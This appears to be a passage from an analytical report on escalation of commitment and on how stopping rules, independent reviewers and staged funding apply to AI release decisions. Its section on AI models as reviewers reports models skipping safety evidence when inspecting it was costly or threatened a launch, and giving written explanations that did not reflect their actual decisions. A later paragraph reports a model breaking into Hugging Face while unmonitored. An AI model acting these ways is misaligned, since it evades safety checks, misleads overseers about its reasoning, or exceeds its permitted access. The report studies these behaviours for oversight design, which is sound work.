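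Barkett and colleagues base their argument on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They argue about AI developers mostly by analogy. Vaughan could follow NASA's decisions about the same seals from flight to flight, but nobody outside the AI companies has been able to follow one known fault through a series of releases.

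### What public records cannot show about motive

Liu reports that online sceptics suspected OpenAI's pause was marketing, or that "safety" might become a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened, and the July break-in was a real reason to stop. But unless the company releases the results, outsiders cannot tell whether it paused a run for safety or because the model was disappointing.

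People's later accounts of their motives are weak evidence, as with the Queensland witnesses. OpenAI's spokesperson had a reason to defend the GPT-4o tests, and the anonymous employees who criticised them may have had grievances or seen only part of the process. Even if all of them were honest, executives often don't know how much an impressive demo or an announced date affected their judgement.

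The known cases are also as unrepresentative as the IT projects that end in inquiries. If a company sees an impressive demo but drops the product after testing reveals a danger, it has no reason to announce the decision. Public demos are bound to be common among the known delays, because companies don't have to explain a delay when nobody was expecting the product.

The most useful documents would record what the executives believed about safety before and after a demo, and what they thought they would lose by delaying. Internal documents sometimes become public. In 2024, a court released Scott's 2019 email about Google as evidence in the US government's lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search.

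## Stopping rules and new decision-makers

Company records rarely show why executives went ahead with a release, but experiments can show which remedies change people's decisions. Researchers have mostly studied two remedies, which are adopting a stopping rule (a condition fixed in advance under which a project or release must stop) and giving the decision to somebody who had no part in starting the project. Both can reduce escalation of commitment, though a badly designed stopping rule can increase it.

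### Five aids for senior executives

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a case like Quality Valve and asked whether to keep a failing new product. Between 45% and 100% kept it, depending on the condition. The researchers then tested five decision aids.

Better information made little difference, and neither did having executives write their own stopping rule at launch. The two aids that worked best were having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule already set for them and bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to stop or continue. The new decision-maker worked slightly better than the rule.

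None of the aids removed the bias. With every aid, commitment stayed above the level in the control group, where 14 of 41 managers kept the product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues later repeated the control condition with their own participants, and 8 of 20 kept the product. All 20 academic experts who saw the executives' figures stopped, so some managers in both control groups may have misread a financial forecast, a mistake neither remedy would fix.

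The weak effect of better information is discouraging, because people who doubt a product's safety naturally respond by ordering more tests. However, these executives were reading sales figures, and a list of dangerous answers from an AI model may be harder to explain away.

### Why the author of a rule matters

A manager who writes a stopping rule at the launch is probably more optimistic than at any later time. Suppose the vice-president leaves the March demo believing that the medicine assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. When asked for a limit, the vice-president offers one in 100, which seems safe to promise because the assistant should never come near it. In September the testers find a rate of one in 200, so the assistant passes. A pharmacist who had not seen the demo would have started from what patients can tolerate, and might have chosen a limit of one in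 2,000, which the assistant would have exceeded tenfold.

People can also excuse themselves from their own rules. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some participants in the 1997 experiments ignored the rule they had written. Someone who wrote a rule can say it was meant for a different situation, whereas someone bound by another person's rule has to ask for an exception.

Queensland's acceptance standard was strict, but the payroll managers could reword it, so in practice it was no stronger than a rule they had written for themselves. The most important thing about a rule is probably who can change it after bad news arrives.

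An outsider who sets the stopping rule may know little about the product and base the rule on whatever is easiest to count. The engineers should therefore explain what can go wrong, and somebody else should decide how much of it is acceptable.

### Rules that a product narrowly misses

A stopping rule can also make people more willing to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a version of the Quality Valve case. In the case, some had launched the valve themselves, while others took over the decision two years later. Half of each group read that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. Everyone then learned that its share had fallen to 23.75%. A second experiment used a minimum of 10% and an actual share of 9.5%.

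| Who decided | Minimum share | Kept the product, no rule | Kept the product, rule narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who launched it | 25% | 67% | 77% |
| Newcomer | 25% | 35% | 69% |
| Person who launched it | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| Newcomer | 10% | 25% | 56% |

Newcomers were about twice as likely to keep the product when it had just missed a stopping rule as when there was no rule. For the people who had launched it, the rule made no significant difference. Without a rule, newcomers were clearly better than the launchers at dropping the product, but a narrowly missed rule removed most of that advantage.

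Liang thinks the rule became a small goal in itself, and that people push harder as they approach a goal. A simpler possibility is that students took the rule to mean the company considered 25% good enough, which made 23.75% look nearly good enough. Students without the rule could only compare the result with the original plan, which was much more optimistic.

In the 1997 experiments, a rule set by others helped executives who had committed themselves to it in advance. Liang's students only read about a minimum and were then free to decide as they liked, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier ones. A threshold that reviewers can override may therefore be worse than none. If the medicine company's limit is one dangerous answer in 2,000 and testers find one in 1,800, somebody will say that the assistant has almost met the limit. The company can guard against this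 by making any failure, however narrow, stop the launch automatically.

### Bringing in somebody new

The case for a new decision-maker looked weaker when tested in a working organisation. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, using a scenario the firm's management had helped design. In the scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 for demonstrations and support staff, hoping to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000.

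Half the participants were asked to imagine that they had authorised the spending, and half that a predecessor had. The feedback also varied, with some participants reading that the decision to authorise the money showed good judgement, and others that it showed poor judgement and could be viewed as a disaster.

| Who had authorised the spending | Continued after praise | Continued after criticism |
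|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the original managers continued, compared with 45% of the replacements. Replacements were much less likely to continue than original managers who had been praised, but original managers who had been criticised were the least likely of all. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep its managers and present disappointing results in harsher terms.

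That would be risky advice for a safety gate. Everyone in this experiment already had accurate information, whereas a real company depends on staff to report problems, and they are less likely to do so if they expect blame. Criticism also seems to make people too cautious. Participants gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. The break-even point is 40%, because a 40% chance of recovering $100,000 is worth $40,000. Original managers required 29% on average after praise and 49% after criticism. Replacements required 41% and 40%, almost exactly the break-even point, although individuals varied so much that nearly half of them took the bet at 20%.

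A new decision-maker may also already have an opinion of the product. Belief inertia can affect even people who had no part in a launch, so Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend somebody with no prior beliefs about the project. For the medicine company, that rules out anyone who watched the demo. The vice-president also couldn't brief the newcomer, who would otherwise pick up the old belief. People can even take on someone else's commitment. Liang cites Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), who called this "vicarious entrapment".

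The original decision-maker may sometimes be the better choice. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented early information about a project as a real option, with the right to abandon it later. People who assessed the project this way took later bad news about a key event more seriously and escalated their commitment less than newcomers did. Presumably they expected to reach a point where they might have to stop. A polished demo followed by a launch date leads people to expect that the project will continue.

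### Judging the decision instead of the result

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation. They found that people escalated less when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Setting a minimum target in advance and making failure less threatening also helped.

The last finding conflicts with the study by Dunegan and colleagues, in which managers escalated more after reassurance. The kind of reassurance may explain the difference. Telling managers that they showed good judgement can sound like an endorsement of the project, while promising not to punish them for an honest failure does not imply that the project is good. No experiment here compared the two directly.

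There is also an economic argument for judging the process. *Economic studies in project escalation and project selection* compares choosing IT projects to playing several slot machines with unknown odds. It can be in a firm's interest to try a risky project with a large possible payoff before a safer one, because the firm can switch if the risky project goes badly. A company that chooses well will then have many failures, and punishing managers for each one would punish good choices.

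At the medicine company, the vice-president's bonus could depend on whether the tests finished on time, the executives saw every dangerous answer, and the file contained a serious account of how the product could hurt someone. The vice-president could then recommend a delay without losing the bonus. But somebody would have to read the account, because the vice-president might otherwise file a superficial one just to earn the bonus.

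Biyalogorsky and colleagues similarly suggest having decision-makers write down how they might be wrong. They also cite Bolton (2003), who found that this kind of analysis is unlikely to remove a bias that did not come from analysis. A favourable impression from watching a demo may be such a bias.

### Ratings that managers avoid giving

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied these remedies in a bank's business lending. If a lending officer rated a borrower as risky enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to a different officer. These measures reduced escalation but did not end it, and they made officers reluctant to give the rating that would trigger them.

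An AI company creates the same temptation if a "high-risk" rating brings months of delay and a "medium" rating brings none. Suppose 20 of 100 systems deserve the high rating, but raters mark ten of those down to medium because they are close to the threshold. The company will then treat 90 systems as safe enough, although one in nine of those is not. This can happen without anyone lying, because ratings near a threshold usually involve judgement.

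Raters do not always give in to the temptation to score a system below the threshold. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in 2026 even though this brought burdensome restrictions. But a company should not rely on its raters to resist the pressure. It can reduce that pressure by putting every product through the same outside review, whatever its rating. It can also increase safeguards in small steps, so that no single step is large enough to be worth contesting, and have outsiders re-rate a random sample of the systems rated "medium". A large cluster of scores just below the threshold would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that engineers had worked to bring their systems below it, as the threshold was meant to encourage.

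### AI models as reviewers

An AI model might seem an ideal uninvolved reviewer because it has no career to protect and did not announce the assistant to reporters. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini escalates its commitment, using 6,500 trials based on Staw's investment exercise.

In the original version, o4-mini gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first investment, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It therefore gave slightly less when it was responsible for the earlier decision, whereas people in the same exercise tend to give more. In another test, o4-mini acted as an outside adviser to a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division. It supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

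That zero is less impressive because, after bad results, the adviser also supported only 12.6% of plans to move the money to the other division. A reviewer that objects to nearly everything will catch every bad plan, but executives will soon stop listening to it.

The model behaved very differently when the prompt gave it a personal stake in the decision. In this version, it was a vice-president who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. In another version, two AI agents discussed the investment before deciding. They escalated in 99% of trials when they had equal authority and in 46% when one of them had the final say. The two-agent result needs checking, because the allocations published for the two groups do not average to the overall figure.

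A good reviewer must also be willing to look for problems. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces SAFE, a benchmark of 900 invented decisions about deploying systems in healthcare, cybersecurity and other fields. The model could inspect safety evidence or skip it and deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence deducted up to 60 points, depending on the scenario.

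When the benchmark offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Tafveez then used 50 scenarios to test what made the models less likely to inspect. In many of these scenarios, models had previously inspected less, so the rates are not typical.

| Model | Evidence is free | Evidence costs 60 points | Evidence is free, but creates a duty to fix problems and could delay or cancel the launch |
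|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

o3 behaved rather like the bank's lending officers. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix problems, its inspection rate rose from 40% to 86%.

Skipping the evidence can be reasonable. If an undiscovered problem always causes a failure, and a model that finds one always halts, then inspecting is worth

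150p − c

points, where p is the chance of a problem and c is the cost of looking. Paying 60 points is a bad deal at a 10% chance (15 − 60 = −45) and a good one at 70% (105 − 60 = 45). The models should therefore have responded strongly to the probability. In fact, raising it from 10% to 70% raised inspection by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect, taking o3 from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for serious ones.

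The models' explanations were a poor guide to why they made their decisions. In one test, Tafveez took cases where Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the evidence and raised the stated chance of a problem. More than 90% of the model's new explanations mentioned the higher chance, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases. If a company keeps a model's written explanation as its record of a safety decision, that record may not show why the model made it.

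The models did much better once they had seen the evidence. When a finding called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. When the problems were minor, they often chose to launch with a partial fix, and for three of the four models, most of these fixes were too vague to check. Queensland's payroll managers were also too willing to launch with a plan for fixing the remaining problems.

The medicine company could therefore use a model as a reviewer if it gave the model the full test report instead of letting it decide whether to look. The prompt should give the model no role in the product's success. The company would also have to fix the prompt in advance and record every run. Otherwise, someone could keep rerunning a reviewer that blocks the launch 90% of the time, with a 41% chance of at least one approval in five runs (1 − 0.9^5). The safest arrangement would let the model raise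 objections for a person to settle, but not approve anything. Neither study showed its models an impressive demo first, so it is unknown whether a demo would sway them too.

### A stopping rule for the medicine assistant

The medicine company could have signed the following rule in February, before the demo.

| Part | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of dangerous answers to 10,000 questions, which an outside pharmacist draws at random from the records of a medicines helpline. An answer is dangerous if it recommends a dose or combination that a standard reference book warns against. Two pharmacists read every answer, and it counts if either of them calls it dangerous. |
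| Threshold | The assistant passes with no dangerous answers or one. At the second, the test ends and the launch is on hold until the team has made repairs and the assistant has passed a new test. |
| Date | The test must finish by September 30 for a November launch. Each day of delay in the test moves the launch back by a day. |
| Owner | The head of patient safety, who reports to the board, gets no bonus for the launch and does not attend the demo. The owner announces the result but cannot waive it. |
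| Changes | The board and the outside pharmacist must agree in writing. They may tighten the rule at any time, but may loosen it only before the test begins. |

The threshold comes from a decision that patients should receive no more than one dangerous answer in 2,000. At exactly that rate, 10,000 questions would produce five dangerous answers on average, and the assistant would pass about 4% of the time. The chance of passing depends on the true rate as follows.

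| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 98% |

The assistant the testers examined in September gave one dangerous answer in 200, so under this rule it would have reached its second after about 400 questions. At a minute per answer, that is about a day's work for the two pharmacists. The executives could then have debated only how to repair the assistant.

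An assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 questions meets the standard but would fail the test more often than it passed. A full test would also take each pharmacist about four weeks. The company could make such failures less likely with a larger test. With 40,000 questions and a limit of 12 dangerous answers, that assistant would pass about 94% of the time, while one that gives a dangerous answer exactly once in 2,000 questions would pass only 4% of the time. But the reading would take each pharmacist about 17 weeks, so the company would have to start in early June.

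Repeated attempts could also defeat the rule. An assistant that gives dangerous answers to one in 2,000 questions would have about a one in three chance of passing the 10,000-question test at least once in ten attempts, even without improving. The owner should therefore use fresh questions for each attempt, report every result to the board, and allow no dangerous answers on a retest. Allowing none would cut the same assistant's chance of passing each retest to less than 1%.

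## Staged funding and the option to abandon

The medicine assistant's stopping rule would take effect shortly before the launch, when the company would already have spent most of its $11 million. The executives could also have limited early spending by releasing $1 million after the March demo, asking for evidence about safety and sales, and deciding about the other $10 million once they had that evidence.

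Many companies use a method called stage-gate management to fund new products in stages, such as design, development and testing. Each stage ends with a gate, a review at which senior managers either fund the next stage or stop the project. Stage-Gate, a firm that promotes the method, describes it as a way to turn an organisation's best ideas into winning products "quickly and profitably". Managers at these gates mostly judge whether a product will make money, so a safety gate needs its own standard even if the two reviews happen on the same day.

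### What the ability to stop is worth

The argument for paying in stages comes from finance. Someone who pays $2 for the right to buy a share at $50 next month loses only the $2 if the price falls to $40, and makes $8 if it rises to $60. Similarly, a company that pays for one stage of a project gains the right to pay for the next stage but doesn't have to. This is the real option described earlier, and much of its value comes from being able to abandon the project.

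Suppose a project will turn out to be good with probability p and bad otherwise. Let G be the value of going on with a good project, B the value of going on with a bad one, and S the value of stopping. (In the earlier rule for going on, B stood for benefits alone. Here it is what remains after costs and harm, so it is usually negative.) A company that always goes on can expect

pG + (1 − p)B

A company whose gate stops every bad project and no good ones can expect

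pG + (1 − p)S

The gate is worth the difference between the two:

(1 − p)(S − B)

Real gates make mistakes. If managers stop a bad project only with probability q, the gate is worth q times as much. They may also stop a good project with probability r, which costs the company G − S each time. The full value of the gate is then

q(1 − p)(S − B) − rp(G − S)

If a project has a 70% chance of being good, stopping it yields nothing, and continuing a bad project loses $200 million, then a perfectly reliable gate is worth 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million. If managers stop only one in five bad projects, the gate is worth $12 million. If they also stop one in ten good projects, each worth $100 million, they lose an expected $7 million, which reduces the gate's value to $5 million.

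A company that overestimates q may start projects it should have refused. Suppose the first stage of the same project costs $30 million and managers never stop a good project.

| Share of bad projects stopped (q) | Value of the gate | Expected value of starting the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 million | $40 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $12 million | −$8 million |
| 0% | $0 | −$20 million |

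A project like this is worth starting only if managers would cancel at least a third of the bad ones. Executives who approve one because they can cancel it later need some reason to think they would.

A gate can also be worth much less to the company than to everyone else. Suppose a bad version of the product would earn the company $40 million and do $240 million of harm to patients, of which the company expects to pay a fifth. The total net loss is $200 million, but the company loses only $8 million. A perfectly reliable gate is then worth $2.4 million to the company, which will be tempted to spend too little on testing.

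A mistaken stop often does more harm at a commercial gate than at a safety gate, because a company that delays a good product for safety can usually release it a few months later, but it rarely revives a cancelled project. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage gates lead companies to drop projects that could have succeeded, when people usually underestimate the work at the start. A project whose work was underestimated will fall behind its plan even if the product is good, so managers who judge it by its schedule may wrongly cancel it. Baxter et al. also list the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's plans will take, as one of three problems the stage-gate model needs to address.

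### Early and late reviews at Sony Ericsson

Companies often continue projects through these reviews despite poor forecasts (Schmidt, 1996). *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) investigates why by examining how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, allocated money to new products.

In the early stages, a project's business case was too uncertain for anyone to disprove. If a team forecasts that it will sell five million phones two years from now, a sceptic has little evidence with which to dispute the figure. Better information came later, but by then people were increasingly concerned with finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. This fits the completion effect that Conlon and Garland found in their students.

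The third finding is that when somebody did revise a business case downwards, the project got more attention within the company, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Perhaps senior managers who noticed a project in trouble offered it more help, and then wanted that help to succeed. Or perhaps teams admitted bad news mainly about projects strong enough to survive it, in which case the attention was not the cause. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company, so the patterns are unlikely to be peculiar to Sony Ericsson, but two companies are too few to show how common they are.

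At Sony Ericsson, managers lacked evidence at the early gates and were less inclined to use it at the later ones. Safety gates may have an advantage because testers can count dangerous answers as soon as there is a prototype, without waiting for a launch as they would to count sales. The medicine company could have run a large random test in April, before it had a launch date to defend. It would have needed to test the finished version again, since the team would have changed the assistant by then.

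Extra attention from executives could also help at a safety gate. If they respond to a bad report by giving the engineers another six months, the product may become safe. But they may instead put the same effort into keeping the November date.

### Projects whose goals can shift

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many staged projects only look like options. Someone who buys an option on a share can't make the company more valuable, can look up the share price at any time, and knows when the option expires. A company developing a new technology, by contrast, changes the project's value through its own work, has no market price for a half-finished product, and usually has no date on which the project must end.

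The central difficulty is what Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". No number of failures can show that a project will never work. Engineers who miss a technical target might reach it with more time, and a product that hospitals reject might sell to pharmacies. Each such possibility gives the team another reason to continue, even if it was not in the original plan.

Leaving out a deadline makes a project harder to end, and it can also make the project look more valuable, because an option that lasts longer is worth more in the usual calculations.

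People at different levels also see a project differently. An executive with twenty projects may lose little by dropping one, but the manager who runs it may lose a career opportunity and may not know what else the company could do with the money. Adner and Levinthal think that appointing an enthusiastic champion helps a project start but makes it harder to reassess. Managers at one technology firm they talked to said "death row" when referring to projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

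To keep the option to abandon a project, they propose that the company fix the target market, the technical approach and the deadline at the start, and end the project if it fails on those terms. They acknowledge that this will sometimes waste a promising discovery, so they think real options suit well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad, better than new technologies with many possible uses.

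McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same issue of the journal with *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They agree that organisations tend to escalate their commitments, but they think this definition of an option is far too narrow. A company can also expand, shrink, delay or redirect a project, and the freedom to do so is valuable even if the company never abandons anything. They object especially to fixing the criteria at the start, because a company may learn more about what would count as failure as the project proceeds. They see setting criteria in advance as only one of many practices that help organisations end projects.

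The two sides are partly answering different questions. McGrath and colleagues are right that being able to redirect a project has value, but a company still shouldn't count on the savings from stopping unless something will make it stop, as Adner and Levinthal argue. In the formula, freedom to redirect raises S, because a team that leaves a failing course has something better to move to. It may also lower q, because it gives the team more arguments for staying on that course.

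Suppose that in the earlier example, managers with fixed goals would stop 80% of bad projects, which makes the gate worth $48 million. With flexible goals, S rises from zero to $20 million, but managers stop only 30% of bad projects. The gate is then worth about $20 million (0.3 × 0.3 × 220). Managers with flexible goals would have to stop 73% of bad projects for the gate to be worth as much as it is with fixed goals. Neither article offers data on whether real companies lose that much discipline.

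Failure is easier to prove at a safety gate because the testers need to show only that the present version of the assistant is too dangerous to release, not that a safe future version is impossible. Ten dangerous answers in 2,000 can be enough evidence.

Shifting goals can still cause trouble. After the September report, the vice-president might propose selling the assistant to pharmacists, who would notice a dangerous dose. This could be a sensible use of what the company has learned or a way to keep the November date. The company can allow the change but require a new test with pharmacists, with a limit set by somebody outside the team. Queensland's payroll managers instead changed the standard while keeping the same users.

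### Budgeting for a possible exit

Experiments suggest that thinking of a project as an option can help people abandon it. In 2009 the accounting researcher Christine Denison had some people assess an investment using only net present value, which adds up future gains and losses after discounting the later ones, while others also used real options analysis. The second group was less likely to escalate their commitment when the project went badly.

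Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) similarly found that people who had assessed a project as an option escalated their commitment less than newcomers did. Denison compared two budgeting methods, while Boulding and colleagues compared people with different histories on the same project. Together, the results suggest that expecting a possible exit from a project can matter more than being new to it.

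Option thinking worked better in these experiments than staged funding did at Sony Ericsson, where the bad news was arguable at first and unwelcome later. The participants, by contrast, had a defined choice about a defined project and no colleagues to disappoint. Option-based budgeting will probably help most when the company also has a stopping rule.

### A law that presumes cancellation

An organisation can also make stopping the default, so that a failing project ends unless somebody formally decides to continue it. The United States does this for its largest weapons programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on these programmes.

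The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 originally required the Defense Department to tell Congress about rising costs. It now has two thresholds, both based on cost per unit.

| Type of breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Congress added the last column for the 2006 budget year because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by updating its estimate. In 2009, Congress added a presumption of termination. After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must end the programme unless he or she certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that its managers can control further increases. A programme that survives must restructure and win new approval for its current stage of development.

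The presumption has seldom led to cancellation. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report last updated in 2016, counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and names three programmes that the Pentagon cancelled after such breaches: two helicopters and a set of vehicle radios. Both helicopter programmes had their breaches in 2008, before Congress introduced the presumption. Of the 20 critical breaches from 2009 onwards, only the one involving the radios was followed by a cancellation listed in the report. These numbers are small, and some programmes may have ended later or for several reasons at once.

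POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a campaign group, gives a different figure, four terminations among 37 programmes. The 37 are breaches rather than programmes, and the presumption of termination did not apply to 13 of them because they were only "significant" breaches. In addition, one of the four cancellations that the Congressional Research Service describes dates from 2001.

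Nobody knows how many of the 24 programmes should have ended, so the one-in-eight cancellation rate is not a measure of q. If half of them should have ended, and the three the Pentagon cancelled were among them, it stopped a quarter of the bad ones. That would make the law only slightly better than the weak gate in the earlier example.

The grounds for an exception help explain the result. A weapon that the Pentagon considered essential before its cost rose will normally seem just as essential afterwards, so the breach does little to weaken the case for continuing. The medicine company would have the same problem if it presumed cancellation after a failed test "unless the assistant is important to patients", because the vice-president would already have said in March that it was. An exception should depend on new evidence about the reason the product failed, in this case the danger of its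 answers.

The law's checks also come late. When the Senate debated an early version in 1981, Senator John Tower compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Of the 37 breaches, 20 came when the weapon was already in production. The Secretary may certify the programme as late as 255 days after a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach.

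Managers can sometimes keep a programme below the threshold for a critical breach. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid one. The unit cost of the B-52 bomber's radar upgrade had risen by about 17% in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was a significant breach, which does not require certification. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reports that the Air Force now plans to deliver a basic version first to control costs. This may well be sensible, and it shows that the law can change a programme without putting it at risk of cancellation.

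The measure can also raise false alarms. When the Pentagon halved its order for one small bomb, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and triggered a significant breach. In 2012 Congress relaxed some of the consequences for programmes whose unit cost had risen mainly because of a smaller order.

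Breaches have become rarer. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists 12 critical and 12 significant breaches over the ten years from 2012, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. Analysts have suggested tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes as reasons, and few credit the law itself. The law will also cover fewer programmes in future because, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the defence act for the 2026 budget year raised the spending level at which a programme counts as major.

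### Two programmes that survived a critical breach

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel, its new nuclear missile, had a critical cost breach. That July the Pentagon revoked the programme's approval for full development but let work continue despite a projected overrun of 81%, as Janes reported. According to The Washington Times (2026), the estimated cost has risen from $78 billion to at least $141 billion, and the first flight has slipped by four years to March 2028. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the Pentagon was close to restoring the approval.

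Continuing with Sentinel may have been right. The Air Force has to keep its ageing Minuteman III missiles in service until a replacement is ready, and starting again would extend that wait. But if a programme can continue for more than two years without formal approval, losing that approval has not really stopped it. An AI company that suspends a product's approval would need to specify which work must stop in the meantime.

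Programmes can also have further breaches after certification. GAO found in 2011 that 18 of the 47 programmes with a breach had more than one. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System had critical breaches in both 2009 and 2015.

The Pentagon eventually stopped OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites. The programme had started in stages. According to NUDT (2026), a Chinese military university, the Air Force first paid two companies $160 million each for competing prototypes, then chose Raytheon in 2010. OCX had a critical breach in June 2016, the year it was originally due. The Pentagon certified it that October and gave it two more years, plus six months for unexpected problems.

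After years of factory tests, the Space Force accepted the OCX system from Raytheon in July 2025 and began testing it with the satellites and other equipment it was meant to work with. The Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System* (2026) describes problems "across a broad range of capability areas" that would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on April 17, 2026. By January 2026 it had cost about $6.27 billion, compared with an earlier projection of $3.7 billion reported by DefenseScoop (2026).

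Officials cancelled OCX almost ten years after the breach that was supposed to end the programme by default. By then, realistic tests had shown that switching to OCX could damage a service people already relied on, which is closer to a safety finding than to a cost overrun. The Space Force also had a fallback, because OCX was so late that it had spent the previous decade improving the old control system. Officials compared the work remaining on OCX with what the old system could already do, and decided that more investment was no longer the best choice.

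## Who can halt a release at an AI developer

The medicine company could put one person, the head of patient safety, in charge of its stopping rule. At the largest AI developers, several people and bodies have a say in whether to halt a release, but some can only advise. The evidence on commitment suggests four tests for any such arrangement.

1. **An early enough decision.** Somebody can stop the work before contracts and announced dates make stopping very expensive.
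2. **A standard the team cannot rewrite.** The people who want the release cannot loosen the rule once bad news arrives, as Queensland's payroll managers did.
3. **A decider with no stake.** Whoever decides has not promised the product to anyone and will not profit from it. Ideally they have not already formed a high opinion of it either.
4. **An affordable stop.** The organisation has a fallback, so that halting does not look worse than the harm.

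### How OpenAI decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It applies only to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the medicine assistant would never be reviewed under it.

OpenAI reviews a new or changed product when it could plausibly reach a danger threshold that earlier safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release.

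1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.
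5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive chooses, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

This is clearer than most companies' rules, but it gives the decision to a person with a very large stake in the release. The company's leadership also appoints the advisers, for one-year terms, and can decide without them. The framework says the advisory group has no ability to "filibuster". A company facing an urgent danger shouldn't have to wait for its advisers to meet, but the same rule would let a chief executive approve a release without hearing their advice. As a modest check, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they could find out if the chief executive had overruled the group.

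The framework also provides for reviews during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release. This trigger is least reliable when OpenAI underestimates a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

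### A gate without a plain "no"

If the advisory group is unhappy with a product, it asks for more evidence, more safeguards or a narrower release. None of its three options is to recommend abandoning the product. This is usually sensible, but it changes the question from whether to release the product to what else must be done first.

The fictional company RobotCorp made the same change when it recast a decision about deployment as one about further investment in safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the August 2026 paper that describes RobotCorp, proposes that the decision-maker sign a statement before deciding, claiming to understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. Somebody could meet the first three requirements and still be answering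 the wrong question, so the paper treats the choice of question as a separate gate.

The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The medicine company's vice-president may not need to know how the assistant's underlying model works, but does need to know whether patients would follow a dangerous answer. The paper's team devised ways to test a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them, so nobody knows whether signing such a statement would change a decision or just add paperwork.

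### Changing the rules while a model waits

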